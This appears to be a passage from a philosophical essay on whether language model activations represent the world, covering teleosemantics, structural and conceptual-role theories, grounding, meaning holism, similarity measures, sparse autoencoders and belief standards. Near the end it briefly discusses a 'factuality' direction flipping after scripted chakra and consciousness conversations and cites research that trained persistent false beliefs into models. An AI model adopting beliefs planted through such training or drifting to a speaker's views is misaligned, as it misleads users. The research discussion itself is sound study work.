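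The main objection is that a state's function is not specific enough to settle what it represents. Dretske's own example was a kind of bacterium with tiny internal magnets, which guide it down towards mud with little oxygen. The magnets' function might be to indicate low oxygen or magnetic north, and evolution would have favoured them either way. Similarly, training would have favoured a state that tracks Monday, the word "Monday", or whatever makes "Tuesday" likely to come next. The philosopher Bergman argues that we should accept that some representations have indeterminate content, much as some words are vague. That seems tolerable for a frog, but for a language model it would leave open whether the model knows anything about the world or only about text.

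Another objection comes from Donald Davidson's "Swampman", an exact duplicate of a person that lightning creates by accident. It has no history, so on a strict version of teleosemantics its thoughts are about nothing. Language models provide more realistic cases. ROME calculates a new value and writes it into the weights, and Ravfogel and colleagues calculated vectors for thousands of subjects instead of training the vectors. Nicholas Shea's "varitel semantics" can handle these cases better than a theory that relies on evolution alone, because it lets functions come from learning, a contribution to the system's survival, or design. An edit could therefore have content because an engineer designed it to perform a function.

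### When a correspondence counts

The theories so far treat each point separately. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie defend a structural theory, on which a set of states represents a set of things partly because the relations among the states mirror those among the things. Shea accepts this for some representations. The concept-space account seems to need a theory of this kind, since on that account the distances between points themselves carry knowledge.

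The best-known example is the rat's place cells, each of which is most active in one location. Cells for adjacent places tend to have strong connections to each other. In several models of how rats plan a route, the brain runs through these connections while the rat stays still. The connections match the layout of the space, and this match explains how the brain finds a short route to the goal, which no single cell could explain.

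Structural theories are also the ones that Newman's objection threatens most. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, accepts that correspondences are cheap. He argues that one can ground content only if the system exploits it in a way that explains its success at some task. This involves two conditions, which he takes largely from Shea:

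- **Causal sensitivity.** Something in the system has to respond to the relation. The neurons in a brain might differ slightly in colour, and those differences might mirror something outside, but nothing in the brain responds to them.
- **Success relevance.** The match has to help explain why the system succeeds. Distances in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would not explain how the frog catches flies.

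The evidence that the weekday ring meets the first condition is mixed. Moving an activation from one day's position to another's changes the answer, so later layers respond to where a point is. Williams observes that the causal tracing by Meng and colleagues did not test for sensitivity to relations *between* activations, and much of the work on weekdays doesn't test for it either. In Llama-3.1-8B, the calendar circle doesn't seem to do the addition. If later layers only need to tell seven regions apart, it could make no difference to the computation that Monday's region is next to Tuesday's.

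Williams cites Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick for an example of possible sensitivity to a relation. They found that a vector extracted from a prompt about Poland and Warsaw also moved the model from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu". The vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

To apply the second condition, we have to know what the model's task is. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but few people have heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to state the facts, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Williams thinks the task depends on how the model was trained. Pretraining rewards predicting a likely next word, whether or not the resulting statement is true. Later training on human ratings rewards answers partly because they are true. So the same ring of weekdays could represent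 different things in a base model and in the chatbot made from it, although Williams allows that a base model might represent the world as a step towards predicting text.

He proposes an experiment to find out. Researchers would adjust a layer's geometry to match the real world more closely, then adjust it to match the statistics of word use instead, and see which change improves the model's performance more. Weekdays are a poor test because the calendar and the word statistics put them in the same order. Capitals are a better one because people may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, the capital.

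Chen and colleagues (2023) did part of this by pushing two models' activations for cities away from the cities' true coordinates, which made the models worse at naming the right country. Pushing towards the true coordinates helped only a little. Williams objects that the test should have scored probable answers instead of true ones, because both models had been trained only to predict text. Williams also objects that Chen and colleagues didn't try the rival geometry. The curve of years in GPT-2 suggests what they might have found if they had. Recent years take up far more of the curve than earlier ones, which looks more like how people write about the past than like the calendar.

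### The state's role among other states

Conceptual role theories, which Gilbert Harman and Ned Block developed, hold that a state's content is the role it plays in a system's thinking. A state represents Monday, for example, because it leads to "Tuesday" when the question is about the next day and is associated with alarm clocks and the end of the weekend. The theory's main advantage is that it covers concepts of things nobody can see, such as justice and prime numbers.

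Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply conceptual role theory to language models. They argue that we can tell whether a model has meanings only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not from its design, training data or training objective. If they are right, researchers who study the geometry of a model's internal states are also studying what those states mean.

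Putnam's shuffle is a serious problem for this theory because it preserves every internal role. Piantadosi and Hill can accept that, since they hold that meaning does not depend on reference, the link between a word and a thing. Others keep reference and add something to determine it. A "two-factor" theory combines the internal role with a causal link to the world. A "long-armed" theory extends the role into the world, so that turning up for work on Monday would be part of what makes a thought be about Monday. Defenders of the theory also have to explain how much of a role can change before the content changes.

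Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, reports a widespread view that neither the information a state carries nor the use a system makes of it is enough on its own to determine what the state represents. Information works well for perception and use works better for abstract concepts, so many recent theories combine them. Either is enough to choose among the 14 pairings if we count the model's input and output words, but connecting the word "Monday" to the day itself is much harder.

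### A model that has only read

In 1990, Stevan Harnad asked whether someone could learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each string of symbols leads only to more symbols, never to the things they stand for. Bender and Koller (2020) made the same argument by imagining an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the islanders' messages, and eventually starts replying in place of one of them. The octopus might write sensibly about coconuts, but it has never come across one and couldn't pick one out. Bender and Koller think a model trained only on text is in the same position.

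In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five meanings of "grounding", including a connection to the senses and agreement between speakers. They focus on referential grounding, the link between a representation and what it represents. They argue that this link requires a causal connection to the thing represented and a suitable history of selection, and that a language model can have both.

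The causal connection can run through other people. Someone who has only read about quarks or ancient cities can still think about them, and text is connected to the world through the people who wrote it. Selection comes from later training that rewards accurate answers, which preserves internal states that help the model answer truthfully because they carry information about the world. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that predicting text can be enough in a narrow domain. A model that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game may come to track the position on the board because this improves its predictions. On their view, adding a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's internal states to represent the world, since what matters is what training selected those states to do.

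Williams doubts that the causal connection is as good as this suggests, because people constantly write about things that are absent, fictional or false. The argument from selection also has a weakness, because human raters reward answers that they *believe* to be true. Training therefore favours states that track the raters' opinions when those opinions are wrong, and can't distinguish them from states that track the truth when the opinions are right. This problem, which also arose with the magnets, would be less serious if the reward depended on facts about the world, such as whether a program runs.

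Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model can inherit reference from the community whose words it uses, much as we can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, argues that language models are models of their training text. In a 2022 survey (cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026), about half of the researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

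Weekdays are an easier case than coconuts. Today is Monday because people count it as Monday, and they keep that count largely in writing. A model that has learned how people use the seven names has therefore learned most of what there is to know about the order of the days. The octopus can't learn as much about coconuts from how people use the word, because what coconuts are like doesn't depend on what people write.

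Coelho Mollo and Millière have since raised the possibility that a model's states have contents that match no human concept. The ring might then track something that is close to the days of the week but has no English word.

### Testing a claim about representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three conditions that many theories share into tests that experimenters can run before philosophers agree on a theory. She treats the whole pattern of activations across a task's inputs as the vehicle, the thing that does the representing, because a single vector carries information only relative to some way of decoding it. For the weekdays, the vehicle is the whole ring rather than any single point on it.

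1. **Information.** A probe can read the day from activations it has not seen before.
2. **Use.** Suppose that an intervention makes every plausible probe less certain of the day, and leaves the activation otherwise unchanged. The model should then do worse at the task. (A plausible probe is one that could resemble how later layers read the activation, so it should be simple and probably linear.)
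3. **Misrepresentation.** An activation can carry the wrong day, and later layers then treat the input as if it had mentioned that day.

The third condition would let us call it an error when a model answers "Wednesday" for "the day before Tuesday", and moving the activation to Monday's point should correct the answer. The grids of words that Lepori and colleagues called "inert" meet the first condition but seem to fail the second for the tasks they tested.

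Harding lets the researcher specify the task, so her tests don't determine whether a state represents the word or the day, a question she says she means to avoid. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman objects that tying representation to a task makes it less useful for explaining what a model does in general. Yetman also questions the link between representation and success. Someone who always reads a map of Toronto with north and south reversed will reliably get lost, but it is still a map of Toronto. The "opposite day" prompts described earlier are similar, because a model that reliably gives wrong answers may have to represent the right ones to avoid them. A defender of the link could reply that a wrong answer to these prompts counts as success.

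### Concepts or whole facts?

So far we have treated activations as the vehicle of representation, but a model that isn't running has none, and we would still say that it knows the order of the days of the week. Chalmers compares such a model to a sleeping person, who still believes that Paris is the capital of France. He places a model's standing beliefs in its weights and its active judgements in its activations.

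Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, adds that a single model can use several formats. Some representations are nominal, like the number a tokeniser assigns to a word, which has no meaningful relation to neighbouring numbers. Others are directions, and in others the distances carry the information. Distances represent something only if some operation uses them, as attention does when it compares two positions. A ring of weekdays could therefore represent the order of the week in one layer but not in another, where no operation uses its distances. The arbitrary keys of the stored-fact account would be nominal, while the concept-space account requires distances that the model uses.

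A model may represent whole propositions, such as "Paris is the capital of France", or only concepts, such as Paris and France. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". A list of active concepts leaves out how they combine and whether the resulting proposition is a belief or a goal.

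He classifies sparse autoencoders as mainly a method for finding concepts, and causal tracing as a method for finding propositions. Binding joins concepts into a proposition. Feng and Steinhardt found that when a text connects a name with a country, the model's vectors for the two share values in a "binding subspace". A later method uses these shared values to recover statements such as "Greg lives in Italy" from the activations.

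This matters for the choice between a catalogue and a space because a catalogue entry is a proposition, true or false by itself, whereas a point in a space is a concept, which can't be true or false. But Chalmers allows propositions that don't have the form of sentences. A whole ring can be right or wrong about the week, just as a map can be right or wrong about a city without containing any sentences.

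A catalogue could store which day follows which as seven separate facts and change any one of them, so that Wednesday follows Monday and everything else stays the same. If the facts come from the order of the days on a ring, any reordering changes at least three of them. Swapping Monday and Tuesday, for example, gives the order Sunday, Tuesday, Monday, Wednesday, which changes what follows Sunday, Monday and Tuesday. Changing one fact alone would give two days the same successor, and changing only two would split the week into two separate loops. So if an edit changed a model's answer for the day after Monday to Wednesday and left its other six answers the same, the seven answers could not all come from the order of the points on one ring.

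## Whether content stays the same when representations change

If a model represents the days of the week as a ring of seven points, what each point represents seems to depend on where the other six are. Training, editing and context all move such points. Either the model can keep the same concept of Monday when the points move, or it acquires a new one each time. Philosophers were already arguing about this in the 1990s, when neural networks were tiny.

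### Concepts as positions

Paul Churchland proposed that a concept's content is its position in a network's state space, which has one axis for each neuron. Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019), in *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, describe his concepts as partitions of this space, each with a prototype at its centre, much like Gärdenfors's regions of colour. In one of Churchland's examples, each face has a position along dimensions such as nose width, and two faces look alike if their positions are close.

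In 1992, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied that, on this view, no two people would share a concept, because a position has meaning only within its space and no two people have the same space. Learning anything new would also alter the space, and with it all of the learner's concepts. Philosophers call this interdependence of concepts meaning holism. By the same argument, all of a language model's concepts would change at every training step, since each step adjusts nearly all the weights.

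The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) lists problems that would arise if the meaning of a person's words depended on all of her beliefs. Suppose Ann used to believe that dogs make good pets and no longer does. On this view, "dog" and "pet" now mean something new to her, so there is no single claim that she once accepted and now rejects. She therefore would not have changed her mind, and for the same reason she could not disagree with anyone else.

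*Holism* (Block, 1998) describes three replies that holists have given. Some say similar meanings are enough. Others divide meaning into two factors, so that what a word refers to can stay fixed while its role in thought changes. A few accept that there is no real difference between changing a meaning and changing a belief.

### Comparing distances

Churchland took the first line and needed a way to measure similarity between different spaces. Laakso and Cottrell (1998) supplied one in *How Can I Know What You Think?* and published a fuller version in 2000. They measured the distance between every pair of points in each network and correlated the two lists of distances. This is essentially RSA with a second network in place of a hypothesis. The method works even if the networks have different numbers of neurons, and shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly enlarging one of the spaces doesn't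 change the result.

They tested it on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. To imitate species with different senses, they encoded the samples in four ways. Three encodings represented the intensity of light at 12 wavelengths, using decimals, binary digits or a bump of activity spread over several units. The fourth gave only the sample's number in a list sorted by colour.

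Networks with the same encoding but different random starting weights had correlations above 0.87. Networks with different encodings of the light had correlations above 0.8, though these were somewhat lower when one network had only the list numbers. In a second experiment, networks with 3 to 10 hidden neurons had correlations of about 0.93 when they shared an encoding, but only about 0.3 when one received decimals and the other received list numbers. Laakso and Cottrell attribute the low figure to shorter training, but it matters because it comes from comparing the two most different encodings.

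The high figures may also say little about how the networks arranged the colours. Suppose that each network gathers every colour into one tight cluster, and that the distances between clusters average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, with no relation between one network and the next (invented numbers). About a fifth of all pairs then have distance 0, and the rest have distances near 1. The shared part of the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1² = 0.16, the part peculiar to each network is 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.032, and the correlation is

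0.16 / (0.16 + 0.032) = 0.83

The two networks classify the same samples as red, but red is closer to yellow in one and closer to blue in the other. Training on the same five labels guaranteed part of the agreement between them.

### What similarity leaves out

Fodor and Lepore (1999) were not persuaded. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, they argued that Churchland had confused neural space, whose axes are neurons, with semantic space, whose axes are properties such as hardness or weight. Laakso and Cottrell had shown how creatures with different numbers of neurons could be in similar brain states. That did not answer Fodor and Lepore's question, which was how people with different beliefs could have similar concepts.

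In one of their examples, two people both place rocks by hardness, colour and weight, but one of them also has a dimension for how alive things are and thinks rocks are more alive than turtles. Churchland had suggested comparing only the part of the larger space that matches the smaller one, and in that part their concepts of a rock coincide. The example is a good objection to comparing parts, but a weaker one to comparing all the distances. Suppose that for the first person a rock is 1 from a brick and 3 from a turtle, and a brick is 3 from a turtle. The second person has an extra axis on which rocks and turtles both score 4 and bricks score 0. The distances, in the same order, become 4.1, 3 and 5, and their correlation with the first person's is about −0.07. The measure detects the strange belief, but it provides no principle for deciding how low a correlation can fall before two concepts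 count as different.

Fodor and Lepore also argue that similarity can't replace sameness of meaning. Things are always similar in some respect, and it matters which. A fake diamond is very like a diamond, but someone who wants a diamond won't settle for a fake. Being in a coma is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" isn't true if Nixon is in a coma. Likewise, a language model's activations for Sydney and Canberra may be close together, but the model has to distinguish the two cities to name the capital of Australia.

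Their most basic objection is that two concepts can be similar only if something in them is identical. If Ann and her brother have similar concepts of a cat because both believe that cats are mammals, they must mean the same thing by "mammal". Laakso and Cottrell's method also needs something to be the same in both networks, because correlating two lists of distances requires knowing which point in one network corresponds to which point in the other. They matched the points that were produced by the same colour sample.

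The pairing isn't circular, because it assumes only that the two networks received the same samples, not that their states have the same meaning. But it does mean conceding that causes determine part of the content. Fodor and Lepore then ask why causes shouldn't determine all of it. If a state represents red because red things cause it, a state could represent dogs because dogs cause it, and its position would be irrelevant.

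A further difficulty is what the philosopher Calvo Garzón calls collateral information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism gives his example of two people thinking about their grandmothers, where the grandmothers differ in name, age, looks and character. If everything a person knows about her grandmother shapes the pattern of activity, the two patterns will hardly match. One answer is to compare only the information that matters in a given setting. When someone offers sugar with coffee, for example, it matters that sugar is sweet, but people's other beliefs about sugar rarely matter. For a language model, this means choosing which items and prompts to compare before measuring anything, and that choice will partly determine the result.

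### What survives a change of coordinates

Laakso and Cottrell were right to ignore coordinates. Elhage and colleagues' point that one could rotate a transformer's whole residual stream is easy to check. Let R be a rotation. Replace every activation h by Rh, every matrix V that writes to the stream by RV, and every matrix W that reads from it by WRᵀ. Each reader then computes

(WRᵀ)(Rh) = W(RᵀR)h = Wh

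because RᵀR leaves every vector as it was. For example, a reader (2, 1) applied to the activation (3, 1) gives 7. A quarter turn changes them to (−1, 2) and (−1, 3), which also give 7. The rescaling step causes no trouble, since it depends on the length of the vector and a rotation preserves length. (Engineers can move any adjustments to single coordinates into the neighbouring matrices first.) The rotated model gives the same answer to every prompt, although almost every number in its activations has changed. If the original represents Monday, it would be strange to deny that the copy does.

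Inside an MLP, we can still reorder the neurons, but we can't rotate the representation freely, because the function f sets negative numbers to zero one neuron at a time. The result therefore depends on which axes the neurons lie along. For example, applying f to the vector (1, −1) gives (1, 0), which has length 1. If we first rotate the vector by a quarter turn, it becomes (1, 1), which has length √2 and which f leaves unchanged. Rotations preserve length, so no later rotation can remove the difference.

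Some other parts of the model allow more freedom to change representations than the residual stream does. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key. Multiplying every key by an invertible matrix, and every query by the inverse of its transpose, leaves all the scores unchanged. The same is true of final activations and word vectors, as described earlier for the direction account.

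| Change that leaves the output the same | Where it is possible | What changes | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Residual stream | Coordinates | Distances and angles |
| Stretching one set of vectors and undoing it in the set that multiplies them | Queries and keys; final activations and word vectors | Distances and angles within each set | Dot products between the sets; whatever a linear probe can read |
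| Renumbering | Neurons in an MLP | Which neuron is which | Each neuron's activity and effect |

(Many models mark word order by rotating queries and keys, which restricts the second kind of change.)

The second row of the table is awkward for the concept-space account. A ring of weekdays among the keys of an attention head could become a long ellipse, with Monday closer to Thursday than to Tuesday, and the model would behave exactly as before. As Mallory argued, distances can carry content only where something in the network depends on them. The way a state connects inputs to outputs stays the same under every change in the table. This shows that the rotated copy represents whatever the original did, but it doesn't show what either of them represents.

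### Agreement between separately trained models

Agreement between separately trained models would be informative because, unlike agreement between a model and a rotated copy of it, it isn't guaranteed. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that such agreement is increasing. They compared the similarities that different models assign to the same pairs of inputs, and found that agreement grew as models became more capable, even between text and image models. They attributed this to the models all coming to approximate the same reality. But agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

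In 2025, Jha and colleagues learned to translate text embeddings from one model's space into another's without being told which points corresponded. Their test was stricter in this respect than Laakso and Cottrell's, which had to pair the points by their causes. A space with thousands of unevenly spread texts has so many irregularities, unlike a regular ring of weekdays, that its shape can reveal the pairing. But the shape still reveals only which state in one model corresponds to which state in the other, and both models could be tracking how people write.

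Gröger and colleagues (2026) questioned the trend itself. According to Landau and Keren, Gröger's team proved that larger models have more chances to agree by accident, and much of the reported alignment disappeared when the team corrected for this. Accidental agreement can increase with size, for example, when a researcher compares every layer of one model with every layer of another and keeps the best match. Two 10-layer models give 100 comparisons, while two 80-layer models give 6,400. Even if the scores were independent and purely random, the larger models would seem to agree more, because the best score would on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for the 10-layer models and about 3.7 for the 80-layer models.

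Some local agreement remained after the correction. That might be enough to reconstruct the ring of weekdays, since this only requires knowing each day's two neighbours. It would not show how far the days are from the months, or whether two models have the same overall arrangement of concepts.

The choice of measure also matters. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes many competing ways to compare neural systems, and Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that representational similarity analysis (RSA) can mislead researchers about mechanism. For example, if all the red samples in a test were also the darkest, a network that used only hue and one that used only brightness could arrange the samples in much the same way. The earlier finding that separately trained models shift words in similar ways when the context changes is harder to attribute to chance, but it too comes from models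 trained on similar text.

### Different features from the same activations

The same model can appear to have different contents when examined with different sparse autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. Each autoencoder had 131,000 features, but only about 30 per cent were shared. If every feature were one of the model's concepts, the model would have two largely different sets of concepts at the same time.

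Suppose that some activations are (1, 0), some are (0, 1) and some are (1, 1). An autoencoder can describe them all with one feature along each axis. The coefficients for (1, 1) then add up to 2, and training penalizes this sum. If the autoencoder adds a third feature along the diagonal, it can describe (1, 1) with a single coefficient of √2 ≈ 1.41. When there are many more combinations than features, the autoencoder can't give each combination its own feature, and its starting values may decide which combinations get one.

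Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. This is a problem for anyone who infers a model's contents from a single dictionary of features, but less of a problem for the direction account, which requires only that some set of directions be the right one. Features that keep reappearing across autoencoders are better candidates for those directions. Where the model has a curve, two autoencoders may divide it at different points, so that their features differ even though the curve, and perhaps its content, is the same.

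### When a truth direction reverses

During a conversation, the weights stay the same and there is no change of coordinates to undo. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, false answers about chakras nevertheless ended up on the side of a "factuality" direction where true answers had been. There are three ways to describe this:

- **The direction changed its meaning.** It stood for truth at the start of the conversation and for something else at the end.
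- **The model changed its assessment.** The direction still stands for truth, and the model now treats the false answers as true.
- **The direction never meant factuality.** It stood for something that usually goes with truth and came apart from it here.

A holist who sees no difference between changing meanings and changing beliefs will treat the first two descriptions as the same. To tell them apart, we need landmarks, which are statements that the conversation gave the model no reason to reassess. If the direction's meaning had changed altogether, the landmarks should have moved too, and a new regression fitted to them at the end of the conversation should give a different direction. But the answers to generic science questions mostly stayed on their original sides, which counts against a general change of meaning (subject to the earlier reservation about the choice of layer). A change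 of meaning for one topic only is harder to rule out, and it is also hard to distinguish from a change of assessment.

If the model has changed its assessment and now treats itself as having conscious experiences, it should also answer differently when asked whether switching it off could harm it, even if that subject hasn't come up before. Pushing the activation back along the direction should reverse those answers too. If the reversal affects only questions very similar to those in the conversation, the model is more likely to be repeating a position than reasoning from it.

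The third description has a precedent in the same study. The first direction that Lampinen and colleagues fitted reversed on opposite day, as did a similar one for ethical answers, perhaps because it tracked the answer the model was supposed to give. Adding opposite-day prompts to the training data removed that impostor but could have let in another, as four cases show:

| Question | True answer | Answer the speaker should give | Answer the speaker accepts |
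|---|---|---|---|
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | No | No | No |
| The same question on opposite day | No | Yes | No |
| Do chakras have spiritual power? (after the chakra conversation) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? (after the chakra conversation) | No | No | No |

The regression was trained on cases like the first two. These distinguish the true answer from the answer the speaker should give, but not from the answer the speaker accepts, since someone playing opposite day still knows the right answer. Only the third case separates the true answer from the one the speaker accepts, and there the direction matched what the speaker accepts. A direction for what the current speaker accepts would fit all four rows. It would also explain why the margin swung back and forth in the scripted argument about consciousness, and why a science-fiction story had so little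 effect, since the characters in a story aren't answering the questions.

Another candidate is whether a statement fits the text so far. Lampinen and colleagues cite experiments by Ravfogel and others, who found that a linear direction for truth can form merely because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Such a direction could reverse in a text full of falsehoods. But this explanation doesn't obviously account for why the chakra conversation did not affect questions about physics, so it fits the results less well.

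To tell whether the model's assessment changed or the original direction never represented factuality, researchers could look for a second direction that tracks the truth throughout. They would fit it to many conversations in which the speaker holds false views, test it on new conversations about other subjects, and use a control task to check that the regression hadn't just memorised the topics. If such a direction exists, and pushing along it makes the model drop the role and correct itself, then the model kept track of the truth all along and the original direction represented the speaker's opinion. If a thorough search finds none, it becomes more plausible that the model has no assessment apart from the speaker's, and the last two descriptions would then differ little.

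### How stable a belief has to be

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards that an internal state should meet, to some degree, to count as a belief. Accuracy means the state is right about things the model can be expected to know. Coherence means its verdicts fit together logically. Uniformity means it works the same way across subjects. Use means the model's output depends on it.

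The factuality direction does well on accuracy at the start of a conversation but badly on one topic at the end. That alone doesn't disqualify it, since people have false beliefs too, but it means accuracy tests should include long conversations as well as isolated questions.

The margin between the scores for "Yes" and "No" doesn't measure coherence. Suppose the regression gives "Yes" a score of 2 and "No" a score of −1. As probabilities of being true, these are 0.88 and 0.27, which add up to 1.15, close to the 1 that logic requires. Scores of 4 and 1 would give the same margin, but the probabilities would be 0.98 and 0.73, so both answers would count as probably true. Measuring coherence therefore requires the separate scores for each answer, which Lampinen and colleagues also analysed. A harder test would use several statements at once, such as "I am a language model", "No language model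 is conscious" and "I am conscious". A model that had really come to represent the third as true would have to stop representing at least one of the others as true.

Whether the direction works the same way for every subject depends on which description of the reversal is right. If the model changed its assessment, the direction may still be uniform, and only the model's judgments about one subject changed. If the direction represents the speaker's opinion, it may also be uniform, but it tracks opinions rather than facts. Measuring accuracy on isolated questions can't distinguish the two cases, because the speaker there is nearly always a truthful assistant.

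Steering along a related direction had opposite effects on answers about chakras before and after the conversation. Such a state may still influence the output, but not as consistently as one would expect of a belief.

None of the four standards includes a requirement for how long a state must last. A belief doesn't have to survive every change, since a good reasoner gives up beliefs when the evidence is against them, but the cause of the change matters. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, replaying a script was enough to cause a change, although the script contained only claims about chakras and no new evidence for them. People who argue first for one side and then for the other don't change their beliefs each time they switch, so the state that swung back and forth in the scripted argument is better described as a position in a debate. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* raises the same issue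 for goals, because its conclusion about whether models have beliefs and desires depends largely on whether their outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation.

Reversing an activation also leaves the weights unchanged. If the same model is asked about chakras in a new conversation, it gives its usual answer. In Chalmers's terms, the model's active judgement reversed, but its standing belief, in the weights, did not change. By contrast, the false claims that Slocum and colleagues trained into models lasted from one conversation to the next and mostly withstood argument, so they are better candidates for beliefs than anything a script can reverse.
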